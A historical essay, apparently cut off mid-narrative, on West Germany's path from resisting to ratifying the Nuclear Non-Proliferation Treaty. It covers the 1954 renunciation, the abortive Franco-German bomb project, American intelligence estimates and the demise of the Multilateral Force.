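# West Germany and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from opposition to ratification, 1966–1975

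## What did the treaty ask of West Germany, and what had Bonn already given up?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits most of the world's states either not to spread nuclear weapons or not to acquire them. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state, including West Germany (formally the Federal Republic of Germany), joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

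The West German government in Bonn waited nearly seventeen months before signing the treaty on 28 November 1969, and completed ratification only on 2 May 1975, even though it had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons. How much the treaty took away from West Germany depends on the exact wording of the 1954 promise and the treaty.

### The treaty's articles

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven short articles. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever", not to manufacture them, and not to seek or accept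 help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", since a device for excavating a harbour would also work as a bomb. Neither article defines "control", which mattered a good deal to West Germany because it had American nuclear weapons on its soil.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to reveal any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. Nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty for their own plants. A state may negotiate its agreement alone or "together with other States", a phrase that left room for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already ran its own inspections in West Germany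 and its neighbours.

Article IV affirms the right of every member to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Under Article VI all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline and includes no provision for inspection. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It also provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a fixed term. In 1995 the members chose to continue it indefinitely.

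A government that signs such a treaty accepts the text and declares that it means to join. It does not yet take on the treaty's duties, though under international law it should not undermine the treaty in the meantime. Before it can ratify, it must get whatever approval its constitution requires. In Bonn the federal parliament, the Bundestag, had to approve the treaty by law, and in Washington the Senate had to consent. Ratification takes effect internationally when the government deposits a document, the "instrument of ratification", with the governments in Washington, London and Moscow, as Article IX provides. For a state that ratifies after the treaty has come into force, the duties begin on the day of deposit. West Germany signed in 1969, the Bundestag voted on 20 February 1974, and the deposit followed in May 1975, so Bonn was a signatory but not a party for more than five years. *Bonn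 und die Bombe* (Kuentzel, 2014), a critical history of West German nuclear policy, reprints the formal declarations the government issued at signing and at deposit.

### The 1954 renunciation

Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, made the earlier promise. In the autumn of 1954, after the French parliament had rejected a plan for a joint European army, nine Western governments met in London to settle how West Germany could rearm. On 3 October Adenauer declared that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The declaration became an annex to one of the treaties that the Western European allies signed in Paris on 23 October. *Protocol No. III on the Control of Armaments, With Annexes* (1955) gives 6 May 1955 as the date the treaty took effect.

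The 1954 declaration, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), was narrowly worded. The Federal Republic undertook "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic weapons. The definition covered complete weapons, parts "especially designed for, or primarily useful in" them, and factories that existed solely to produce them. It excluded all apparatus and materials in civilian or scientific use, so civilian reactors and laboratories could expand. The same declaration restricted long-range missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers, but the allies could lift those limits by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander recommended it and Bonn asked. The text contained no such procedure for atomic weapons. Bonn also accepted supervision by an agency of Western European Union, the defence pact that linked it with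 Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries.

Lutsch (2015), in *The Persistent Legacy*, a study of Germany's place in the nuclear order, treats the declaration as the condition for West Germany regaining much of its sovereignty and entering NATO.

British officials re-examined the text of Adenauer's undertaking while the superpowers were negotiating the NPT. The UK Foreign Office's *German Chancellor's Undertaking Not to Manufacture Atomic, Chemical, or Biological Weapons* (1966), held in copy at the National Security Archive, concluded that on its face the wording ruled out neither manufacture in another country nor the import of finished weapons. According to the conference record, Adenauer's spoken offer had no territorial limit. A working group added the phrase "in its territory" when it turned his words into a formal text, and it seems to have kept no records explaining why. The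 officials doubted that anyone present had seen the phrase as a loophole.

In practice, other rules covered most of the gap. NATO's yearly review, which required unanimity, set the arms that German forces under NATO command could hold, and nearly all West German forces were under that command. The agency that checked their stocks did so regardless of where the weapons came from. Bonn could therefore have imported a bomb only with the consent of every ally. This was not an absolute ban, and at least one ally was interested in cooperating. Krieger's *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (1995) describes a secret French offer in 1957 to develop and produce warheads jointly, which would have been legal because the 1954 pledge applied only to German soil.

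The 1954 pledge did not keep West Germany from taking part in the delivery of its allies' nuclear weapons. In December 1957 NATO agreed to equip allied forces to deliver American warheads, an arrangement known as nuclear sharing, and the West German army and air force took part. Lutsch notes that providing the aircraft and missiles gave Bonn no say over their use. The 1954 text would also have permitted West Germany to share ownership of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s Washington proposed such an arrangement, the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several allies would own and crew together.

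### What the NPT added to the pledge

Article II ruled out nuclear arrangements that West Germany and its allies could still have agreed on. It forbids receiving nuclear weapons as well as making them, wherever they are built and even if the supplier is an ally. Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein saw this as soon as he read the draft articles. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation with West German Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein* (1966), dated 29 December, records his worry that they would foreclose "all of the available options for participation in nuclear defense". American officials answered that the treaty would not affect nuclear sharing or allied consultation, and would allow a future federated European state to inherit the British or French weapons. Bonn spent much of the next three years trying to secure firm commitments on those points.

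Under the NPT, Bonn would also have a legal duty to the Soviet Union, which would be a party to the treaty. Bonn had made its 1954 promise to Western allies, who gave it sovereignty and an alliance in return. Goroku (2018), in *West Germany's Signature of the NPT*, reports that Franz Josef Strauss and other opponents objected to owing Moscow this duty when Moscow would give up nothing for it.

The treaty also changed inspection. The 1954 agency counted arms, and the definition of an atomic weapon excluded civilian equipment. Under Article III, inspectors working for a worldwide agency to which the Soviet Union belonged would enter civilian plants. West Germany hoped to sell reactors abroad, and this was the requirement that would cost it money.

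Historians differ on how much West Germany lost by joining the treaty. Lutsch holds that the NPT codified a non-nuclear status the country already had. Krieger puts more weight on the loss, since Bonn had to give up even a distant nuclear option and accept a permanently inferior rank. The two views are compatible, because West Germany gave up very little that it could have done in 1968 but a good deal that it might have bargained with later. The American briefing for President Johnson's journey to Adenauer's funeral, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traces all the German complaints to one "unspoken consideration": reluctance to renounce atomic power for all time while Moscow still blocked German reunification. That is an American guess at German motives, though a well-informed one.

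### A divided country and its parties

Germany had been divided into two states since 1949, but Bonn claimed to speak for all Germans and refused to recognise East Germany, a Soviet ally. That alone made a treaty open to "all States" awkward for Bonn, because East Germany could join as an equal. The East German law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), printed the text on 30 September 1969, two months before Bonn signed. West Germany was also outside the United Nations until 1973, so it had to press its case on the treaty through allies and diplomacy on the sidelines.

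West Germany's security rested on American troops and nuclear weapons, and Washington understood the leverage this gave it. A Wilson Center introduction to declassified papers on the German nuclear question quotes the British defence minister's record of talks in September 1962, in which President Kennedy warned that if Germany began a weapons programme the United States "might even have to 'haul out.'" Kennedy said this to a British minister, so the remark doesn't show whether Bonn received a similar warning.

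The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), supplied every chancellor until 1969. The Social Democrats (SPD) were the main party of the left, and the Free Democrats (FDP) were a small liberal party that could decide who governed. From December 1966 to October 1969 the CDU, CSU and SPD governed together in the Grand Coalition, which was split over the treaty from its first weeks. Both the CDU and the CSU were also divided between "Atlanticists" and "Gaullists". The Atlanticists put ties with Washington first. The Gaullists, named after the French president Charles de Gaulle, doubted that America would always protect Europe and looked to Paris for an alternative.

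Adenauer, who governed until 1963 and died in April 1967, sided with the Gaullists in his retirement. His successor, Ludwig Erhard, was an Atlanticist. An American record in the National Security Archive shows him in Washington twice in late 1965, seeking assurances about the future treaty. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, also of the CDU, led the Grand Coalition and was inclined to put the decision off. The hardest opponent he had to manage was Strauss, the CSU chairman and finance minister, who had been defence minister from 1956 to 1962. In February 1967 Strauss wrote to Kiesinger that he would fight the treaty, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

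Willy Brandt, leader of the SPD and a former mayor of West Berlin, was foreign minister in the same cabinet. By July 1968 he was urging the government to sign, arguing that Bonn's policy of easing tension with the East would not be credible otherwise. Egon Bahr, his closest adviser and head of the Foreign Office planning staff, also pushed for signing. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, a lawyer by training who was responsible for the subject as the government's commissioner for disarmament, did not. He belonged to a group of diplomats who preferred to ask what a "good NPT" would look like, while accepting that nobody could get one. Even those who wanted to sign were unenthusiastic. In late 1967 an American diplomat estimated that none of the fifty or sixty leading politicians and officials in Bonn supported the treaty.

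### Why the treaty needed Bonn

The treaty does not mention West Germany. To take effect, Article IX requires ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other signatories. But Moscow would not ratify until Bonn signed, and Washington wanted to ratify together with Moscow. Drawing on American files from 1968 and 1969, Goroku shows how this gave West Germany's hesitant government leverage over the whole treaty.

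Soviet leaders still remembered the German invasion a generation earlier, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought West Germany had to sign whether it liked the treaty or not. Western governments also worried, more quietly, that West Germany might seek nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center's account, American officials wondered into the 1960s whether Adenauer's successors would keep his word, even though their own intelligence found no sign of a weapons programme.

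By late January 1969 only seven states had ratified, Britain among them, and other undecided governments were watching Washington and Bonn. In April the Americans proposed that the two superpowers deposit their instruments of ratification on the same day, partly so that Moscow could not dispute Washington's reading of the treaty after the Americans had bound themselves. Bonn welcomed the idea. The proposal tied the American deposit to the Soviet one, and in May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Nixon that Soviet ratification depended on West Germany and asked him to put pressure on Bonn.

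The deadlock broke after Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and announced that he would sign. On 24 November, Nixon and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, signed the instruments of ratification at almost the same hour, a coordinated step that Time's *Improving the Atmosphere* describes. They held back the deposit until March, more than three months after Bonn signed.

### Chronology, 1954–1975

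| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1954 | In London, Adenauer renounces the manufacture of atomic, biological and chemical weapons |
| 6 May 1955 | The protocol containing the renunciation takes effect |
| December 1957 | NATO agrees on nuclear sharing |
| Late 1962 | Kennedy approves a diplomatic initiative for a non-proliferation agreement |
| 17 August 1965 | The United States tables its first treaty draft |
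| Autumn 1966 | American and Soviet negotiators make a breakthrough in secret talks |
| December 1966 | The Grand Coalition takes office under Kiesinger |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; 65 states sign, West Germany does not |
| 20 August 1968 | The Soviet Union and four allies invade Czechoslovakia |
| 13 March 1969 | The US Senate consents to ratification by 83 votes to 15 |
| June 1969 | Kiesinger postpones the decision until after the election |
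| 28 September 1969 | Bundestag election |
| 21 October 1969 | Brandt takes office at the head of an SPD–FDP coalition |
| 24 November 1969 | Nixon and Podgorny sign the instruments of ratification |
| 28 November 1969 | West Germany signs the NPT, adding a statement and a note |
| 5 March 1970 | The United States and the Soviet Union deposit their ratifications; the NPT enters into force |
| 1970 | Bonn and Moscow conclude the Moscow Treaty |
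| 5 April 1973 | Euratom, its non-nuclear members and the IAEA sign their inspection agreement |
| 1973 | West Germany joins the United Nations |
| 20 February 1974 | The Bundestag votes on ratification |
| 2 May 1975 | West Germany deposits its ratification and becomes a party |

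## Did West German governments want a bomb of their own?

The record shows that West Germany made one serious attempt to share in making a bomb, through a secret project with France and Italy, but it shows no national weapons programme. Historians still disagree about what Bonn wanted from that project, and whether it still wanted the same thing after the project collapsed. The answer affects what American pressure could have achieved in 1968 and 1969. The pressure may have prevented a sixth nuclear power if West German leaders were planning to build nuclear weapons, but otherwise it could only take a bargaining position away from them.

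### The project with France and Italy

West Germany's attempt to get a bomb began with a fear that American troops would leave. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the army by a third. The Eisenhower administration tried to dispel the rumour, but Adenauer protested to Washington, and that autumn he wrote that American troops would leave Germany within four years at the latest. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons, traces Bonn's interest in the bomb to this fear of abandonment.

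In October 1956 Adenauer moved Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the defence ministry. On 19 December, days after Strauss had failed to persuade NATO's council to give German forces nuclear weapons, the chancellor complained to his cabinet that Bonn had too little influence in the alliance. According to the minutes, which Kuentzel quotes, he wanted to build up the army faster, bring Europe closer together and produce nuclear weapons in the Federal Republic. He had promised his allies two years earlier not to produce them there. Nothing else in the record points so plainly to a national bomb. But Adenauer made the remark outside the agenda, and it was followed by a French offer rather than a German programme.

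France was working towards its first nuclear test, carried out in 1960, and needed money. In January 1957 Strauss toured a French military research centre in the Sahara and signed agreements on developing "modern" weapons together. His memoirs, published in 1989, describe what followed. Late in 1957 the new French defence minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, proposed a much larger project, in which France and West Germany would each take 45 per cent of a uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France, and Italy the remaining 10. At Easter 1958 the three defence ministers met in Rome and initialled an agreement centred on the joint development and production of warheads. Chaban-Delmas confirmed that the 1954 pledge was no obstacle. Strauss asked his colleagues to replace the word for warheads in the text with a reference to using nuclear energy "for military purposes".

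To hide the project, the ministers agreed to present the German payments to the finance ministry and the Bundestag as a contribution to a European institute for missile research. On 26 February 1958 Strauss assured the Bundestag that the government had no plans to produce nuclear weapons with other NATO states, a month after officials in Bonn had discussed a detailed agreement to do so. Adenauer knew about the project throughout. By Strauss's account, the chancellor told him to go ahead but said he would claim to know nothing if there was trouble.

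Even so, the plan would not have given West Germany a bomb of its own. In Kuentzel's reconstruction, based on interviews and press reports, France would have kept the warheads on French soil and under French control, and promised the Germans access to them in a crisis. Strauss objected that no European country should control nuclear weapons alone. France would not share control, and one of Strauss's close aides later complained that the Germans were to pay while the French kept full command.

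Charles de Gaulle returned to power on 1 June 1958 and cancelled the arrangement, in June according to Lanoszka and in the autumn according to Kuentzel. For years afterwards Strauss pressed Adenauer to raise the subject with de Gaulle in private, without success. A purely German programme had also become harder. In April 1957 the country's leading nuclear physicists had publicly refused to help make, test or use nuclear weapons, and polls that month found that 64 per cent of West Germans opposed nuclear arms for the army, even within NATO.

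### What Adenauer said about his promise

After the French project ended, Adenauer took care not to make the 1954 pledge sound permanent. When President Kennedy asked whether he would stand by it, he said yes, as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He was invoking *rebus sic stantibus*, the legal doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. Adenauer claimed that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in 1954, had walked over to him at the London conference and said in front of everyone that the pledge was subject to this condition. General Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, who had accompanied Adenauer and drafted the pledge, later denied that either man had mentioned the doctrine. A 1962 State Department study could not confirm the story and doubted that the doctrine had much standing in international law.

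Whether or not Dulles said that the pledge bound Bonn only while existing conditions lasted, Adenauer kept saying so. He told de Gaulle this in July 1962, and in January 1963 he told him that Germany wanted no atomic bombs unless world events forced it to want them. Strauss used similar language. In April 1957 he said on television that, as things then stood, the government did not intend to revoke the pledge. A year later the British politician Richard Crossman quoted him as guaranteeing that there would be no German bomb for three, four or even five years, after which a French hydrogen bomb might draw Germany in. Strauss disputed the quotation.

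These statements show that Adenauer and Strauss wanted to keep a way out of the pledge, but not that either man expected to use it. The State Department concluded in 1962 that Adenauer was mainly worried that Bonn would rank permanently below Britain and France, which had bombs. Two accounts fit that view. The physicist Otto Haxel remembered Strauss saying he wasn't foolish enough to think the country could afford atomic bombs, but wanted the possibility as a trump card in negotiations. And in 1965 a senior official in Bonn told the American political scientist Catherine Kelleher that the government gained far more by letting others "persuade" it not to build the bomb than it would by starting to build one. Haxel's account is a memory and Kelleher's source is anonymous, so neither is strong evidence alone.

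### What American intelligence found

Adenauer's answer to Kennedy, and the prospect of a French arsenal, led American officials to look for a hidden programme. The embassy in Bonn reported in July 1962 that there was no deliberate intention to build a bomb, though some leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds". In February 1963 Kai-Uwe von Hassel, who had succeeded Strauss as defence minister, promised Kennedy that Bonn would attempt no nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French. In May Kennedy's national security adviser still ordered the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of Franco-German work on weapons. According to the Wilson Center, the State Department's intelligence bureau found no evidence of it, and a National Intelligence Estimate that June reported "no indications" of a plan for an independent force.

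Three years later, the agencies went into far more detail in the Director of Central Intelligence's *West German Capabilities and Intentions to Produce and Deploy Nuclear Weapons* (NIE 23-66). The estimate is dated 28 April 1966, some months before the superpowers' breakthrough on the treaty. A US appeals panel released a fuller text in January 2025. The analysts began with what West Germany could do if it ignored its promises.

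| Question | The agencies' answer in April 1966 |
|---|---|
| Reactors in operation or under construction | More than 20 for research, 9 for power, 1 for a ship |
| Plutonium that the reactors could make by 1970 | About 1,000 kg a year, enough for well over 100 weapons |
| Plutonium already in the country and ready for use | About 300 kg, most of it American |
| Time to a first device with American or British material | About one year |
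| Time to a first device with home-made plutonium | At least two years |
| Time to build a separation plant for about 30 weapons a year | Almost three years |
| Time to deploy a missile able to reach the western Soviet Union | Five to six years |
| Cost up to the first test | About $200 million |
| Cost of 60 to 100 such missiles | $1–2 billion, and more if on submarines |

The shortest route relied on material that allies had supplied under inspection, and the analysts thought Bonn valued the alliance too much to use it. The longer route required a separation plant to chemically extract the plutonium that reactors make in their fuel. West Germany had no such plant, but planned a small one at Karlsruhe for late 1968 or early 1969. The analysts reckoned that the country could afford the whole force by raising defence spending from about 5 per cent of national output to 7.

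They argued that Bonn could not hope to keep a programme secret, because its allies and the Soviets would notice well before it had a strategic weapon. It would have to defy everyone openly and risk losing American protection, "playing a lone hand against the world". West Germany would "almost certainly" not decide to build nuclear weapons within the next several years, and probably would not have done so even five years later. In the meantime, they expected it to do research that could be useful for weapons without committing itself to making them.

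The analysts also thought that bitter disappointment over reunification, or isolation in Europe beside a hostile France, could change Bonn's mind. It might also matter if Japan, another defeated country allied with the United States, built a bomb without serious consequences. They gave most weight to whether West German leaders believed that Washington would still defend them and would in the end accept a German bomb. They did not expect Bonn's failure to get a share in NATO's nuclear "hardware" to have much effect. Kennedy had justified the MLF on nearly the opposite ground, that it would make the Germans less likely to press for weapons of their own.

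Intentions are harder to assess than capabilities. A whole chapter of the estimate, just before the one on Bonn's likely decision, also remains redacted, so outsiders can't fully check the basis for the analysts' claims. Still, the analysts had every reason to look for a weapons programme, and they had full knowledge of the reactors and the inspections.

### How historians read the record

Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian of the Cold War, and the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy think West Germany really did seek nuclear weapons. Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that Bonn was about to get them. That fear is evidence of how things looked from Moscow, but not of what Adenauer intended. Gerzhoy argues that American threats to abandon the alliance held Bonn back, which presupposes that Bonn wanted the bomb.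 The cabinet minute of 1956 and the Rome agreement are good evidence that it did, for a time. But both predate the project's cancellation, which was de Gaulle's decision rather than Washington's.

Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, call this reading alarmist. They trace it to memories of Nazism and to the fears of officials in the 1960s, which American scholars then adopted. Lutsch, whose research they publish, finds no national nuclear ambition under Adenauer. He thinks West German leaders understood how dangerous any military nuclear venture, whether alone or with France, would be without American approval. In *The German Nuclear Question, 1955-1975* he explains their policy as "limited nuclear revisionism", meaning that Bonn wanted to improve its inferior nuclear position by working within NATO for a larger share in the alliance's weapons and plans.

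The 1956 minute fits poorly with Lutsch's position. So does the judgment of Adenauer's biographer Hans-Peter Schwarz, on which Kuentzel relies, that Adenauer and Strauss would have pursued their own bomb if the alliance had allowed it. But Schwarz and Lutsch disagree less than they seem to. Schwarz describes what Adenauer would have liked, while Lutsch describes what Adenauer thought he could risk, and both treat American consent as the condition for a German bomb.

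Lanoszka argues that Bonn briefly pursued the bomb in 1957 and 1958 and then hedged. In his account, it did not intend to build weapons after that, but it resisted early drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, backed American sharing schemes, acquired nuclear technology and sometimes played on American fears of what a later government might do. His explanation of why the pursuit began is persuasive because Adenauer turned to nuclear weapons just when he expected the Americans to leave. It explains less well why Bonn cared so much about equality with Britain and France, and he concedes that status played a part.

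Kuentzel goes further, arguing that West Germany never renounced the nuclear option and that its governments kept it open on purpose. He starts with the wording of the pledge. In 1952, for a planned European army that never came about, Adenauer had agreed not to develop, possess or make atomic weapons, to import or produce no more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, and to build no reactor above 1.5 megawatts of heat. By 1954 he had got rid of every limit except the ban on manufacture. Kielmansegg later said that the drafters had deliberately left out possession. The civil programme that followed included research on separation and on enrichment by centrifuge, as well as a reactor running on natural uranium, which makes plutonium without imported enriched fuel. At times the programme received money from the defence budget. Kuentzel calls it a "stand-by" programme, one that a government could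 convert to weapons at short notice without ever having decided to build them.

The changes between 1952 and 1954 and the defence money are real, but a country hoping to sell reactors to the world would have wanted most of the same technology. The American analysts of 1966 attributed the programme's size to a belief that nuclear power would soon compete on price, though in the same paper they predicted that Bonn would keep its options open. Kuentzel finished his research in 1991, while the Foreign Office's files were still closed, and relied on dozens of interviews and on documents that he admits he could not read in context.

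An order, a budget line or a warhead design team from after 1958 would vindicate Trachtenberg and Gerzhoy. The defence ministry's files seem to contain little even on the Rome agreement. In 1966 von Hassel apparently knew of only one note, which described just "a kind of" European atomic pool. Confirming Kuentzel's thesis would require minutes showing that officials chose a more expensive reactor or separation plant because it suited weapons. Lutsch's and Lanoszka's explanations are harder to distinguish, because a government that wants a better place in NATO and one that uses ambiguity as leverage will both refuse to give up options. If Lutsch is right, a real voice in NATO's nuclear planning should have weakened Bonn's objections to the treaty. If Lanoszka is right, Bonn should have stayed ambiguous even then and asked for more.

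Until such evidence turns up, the most defensible reading is that Adenauer wanted nuclear weapons in 1956, accepted a French-controlled share in them as the best he could get, and afterwards kept the question open without a plan to settle it. By the time Washington began pressing Bonn to sign the treaty, West Germany had no weapons programme to stop. Washington was asking it to give up an option that its leaders had found useful mainly because others feared it.

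## Why did Washington abandon the Multilateral Force, and what did Articles I and II leave in place?

Washington wanted Bonn to give up, among other things, the Multilateral Force (MLF), a jointly owned nuclear fleet that the United States itself had proposed. The MLF had been the main American answer to the German nuclear question since the last weeks of the Eisenhower administration. Washington dropped it in stages between December 1964 and the autumn of 1966, and only then could American and Soviet negotiators agree on the first two articles of the NPT. By the time the treaty ruled the fleet out, nobody was offering it to Bonn any more.

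### How the fleet would have worked

American officials proposed the Multilateral Force to NATO in December 1960. Five years later Max Frankel of the New York Times wrote its "obituary", which NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018) reprints among declassified papers on the treaty. He reported that the final plan called for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, the type used on US Navy submarines, at a cost of about $5 billion. Four or more allies would share the cost and ownership. Their navies would provide mixed crews so that no government could withdraw a ship or use it alone. Keeping the missiles at sea would also spare the allies the political trouble of nuclear bases on land.

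The crews could have fired only on the order of the American president and at least two other leaders of participating countries, under a procedure that the planners had not yet devised. Washington would therefore have kept a veto over any launch. West Germany would have had much less control than "nuclear sharing" suggests, because it could not have stopped a launch that the president and two other allies wanted.

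In Frankel's account, Kennedy valued the Multilateral Force more as a talking point than as a weapon. Europeans doubted that the United States would risk its own destruction to defend them, and a common fleet might reassure them. Washington also hoped that it would discourage France from building a nuclear force and persuade Britain to give up its own, which would leave German governments without an example to follow. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, talked Kennedy out of letting foreign crews aboard American nuclear submarines. The navy then concluded that surface ships would be better.

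From January 1963, Washington promoted the Multilateral Force mainly to West Germany. That month de Gaulle shut Britain out of the Common Market and signed a treaty of cooperation with Adenauer. Washington feared that France and West Germany would work together on atomic weapons, and it used the proposed fleet to draw Bonn back. The West Germans offered to match the American contribution, with each country paying 40 per cent of the cost, or about $2 billion.

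### Why Bonn wanted it and others did not

*Major Factors Underlying British and German Positions Regarding Nuclear Weapons* (Hughes 1965), a study that the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau sent to the secretary of state, explains German support for the force mainly by fear for the country's own territory. Bonn did not believe that conventional forces could hold off a large Soviet attack, and it regarded American strategic weapons as its only real defence. Six American divisions in the country made that defence believable, but Bonn had never quite lost its old fear that they would leave. A fleet that Americans and Germans owned together looked like a commitment that would be harder to withdraw.

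Status also mattered to the Germans. Britain's bombs had not bothered them, but the prospect of French ones did, and joint ownership promised something closer to equality with both countries. Hughes doubted how strongly the Germans felt about this. He wrote that neither mixed crews nor joint ownership was essential to German security, and that some Germans had begun to feel they ought to want a share in control partly because Americans had prodded them.

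Support at home was also narrower than Bonn's offer of money implied. Foreign minister Gerhard Schröder and defence minister von Hassel backed the fleet. Von Hassel had considered that the American veto might one day lapse, but he became vague about this once he saw that a fleet without the veto would not bind the Americans to Europe. Strauss wanted a European force alongside the American one and would accept the MLF only if it could evolve into such a force. The Social Democrats accepted the MLF without enthusiasm because they thought Washington wanted it.

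Britain's Labour government, which took office in October 1964, had decided that the country would remain a nuclear power. Instead of the MLF, it proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF). Britain would assign its missile submarines to the ANF "irrevocably" but apparently keep ownership of them, and it would hold back as many as half of its bombers for use outside Europe. Hughes left open whether London meant the plan seriously or as a way to sidetrack the MLF, but he thought the British were cool towards a mixed-crew fleet partly because it might spoil a non-proliferation agreement with Moscow.

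France opposed the project and warned Bonn that a nuclear role for Germany was incompatible with reunification. West Germany's offer to pay two-fifths of the cost frightened many of the smaller allies, who saw the fleet as a first step towards German control over nuclear weapons. Sceptics in Washington included members of Congress who guarded atomic secrets and military men who saw little use for the ships. American law also forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries, so a jointly owned force would have needed new legislation.

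The Soviet objection was the one that blocked a treaty. In December 1964 Gromyko told Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, that Moscow would regard the fleet in any form as a "hostile act". The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an internal history of the negotiations, records that Rusk offered to include arrangements to keep the fleet from leading to German acquisition of nuclear weapons. Gromyko answered that locks and technical devices were no protection, because policy could override them.

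In private the Soviet view had been less uniform. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish party leader, told his central committee in November 1964 that Khrushchev had thought the fleet might keep Bonn from getting its own bomb and tie it to Washington, which would restrain it. Gomułka may have overstated this, since he was criticising a leader who had just fallen and with whom he had often quarrelled. He also said that official Soviet policy had always opposed the fleet. The reasoning he attributed to Khrushchev was also the American argument for building the fleet.

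### From Johnson's delay to the end of "hardware"

In April 1964 President Johnson decided to try to finish the MLF negotiations by the end of the year. By the autumn the Germans were talking about going ahead with the United States alone, while British opposition grew. In December Johnson reined in the plan's supporters because he would not press a project meant to unite the alliance if it was only causing quarrels. Washington now wanted the Europeans, especially London and Bonn, to work out their own proposals before it committed to any. With an election due in September 1965, Erhard declined to commit himself until afterwards.

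William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to move faster. In April 1965 he warned his colleagues that the allies might never build the fleet, but that the idea would "linger long enough in the wings" to prevent a treaty. Rusk and the other senior officials who dealt with arms control accepted part of his argument. They continued to support a multilateral force, but agreed to tell Moscow that the treaty they had in mind would neither forbid nor permit the transfer of control of nuclear weapons to groups of states.

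George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for keeping the project. In *The Danger from a Psychotic Germany*, an October appendix to a longer paper calling for American leadership on a collective nuclear force, Ball (1965) warned that without such a force Bonn would feel "rejection and discrimination". He foresaw a national weapons programme, a nuclear deal with France or, as "the real danger", a German political adventure.

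Ball was right that Bonn would resent the loss, but none of the three outcomes he predicted followed the end of the MLF. His predictions were weak even when he made them. Hughes had told Rusk eight months earlier that the West Germans would have to live with it if they got disappointingly little, because only the United States could give them more security than they already had. France still refused to share control of its weapons, so the Franco-German deal Ball predicted had no French partner.

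The Multilateral Force effectively ended in December 1965, when Johnson and Erhard met in Washington and issued a communiqué that did not mention the fleet. The option formally survived, and Erhard came home with assurances that the MLF was compatible with a non-proliferation treaty. In July 1966 Foster went to Bonn and told Schröder and von Hassel that, in his personal view, it made no sense to keep holding out for a "hardware" solution, meaning a share in the weapons themselves, when Congress was so unlikely to change the law. Von Hassel hinted that Bonn might give it up, but three days later Erhard wrote to Johnson that the treaty must leave the option open.

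### From two drafts to one

The main dispute in drafting Articles I and II was whether the treaty would allow an allied nuclear fleet. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not relinquish "control" of their weapons, and both superpowers supported the resolution. Washington believed it could form an allied fleet under such a treaty as long as the United States kept control, while Moscow insisted that the treaty block the fleet.

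In 1965 Britain drafted a treaty that would have banned the transfer of control of nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear state or "any association of States". Bonn objected that this would rule out even a European federation that decided by majority vote. Washington took Bonn's side, and London held its text back. On 17 August the United States submitted its own draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

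The American draft forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state that had none, whether directly or through an alliance. It also forbade any action that would increase the number of states and organisations with independent power to use such weapons. The word "national" protected the MLF, because no single nation would have controlled the fleet. The limit on numbers left room for the European option, the idea that a united Europe might take over British or French weapons. If Britain put its entire arsenal into a European force, the force would replace Britain as a nuclear power and the total would stay the same. Such a force could decide by majority, without a British veto. Lord Chalfont, who spoke for Britain at Geneva, said publicly that his government would rather rule out that possibility.

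The Soviet draft of 24 September went much further. It barred transfer through "groups of States" and denied non-nuclear states any right to take part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Under it, nuclear states could not give allied soldiers control over the weapons "or over their emplacement or use", even if the soldiers served under an alliance's command. Read literally, this threatened the existing "two-key" system, in which German forces operated the aircraft and missiles while Americans kept the warheads. In December Gromyko attacked that system by name, and any attempt to "camouflage" German access to nuclear weapons behind a NATO committee.

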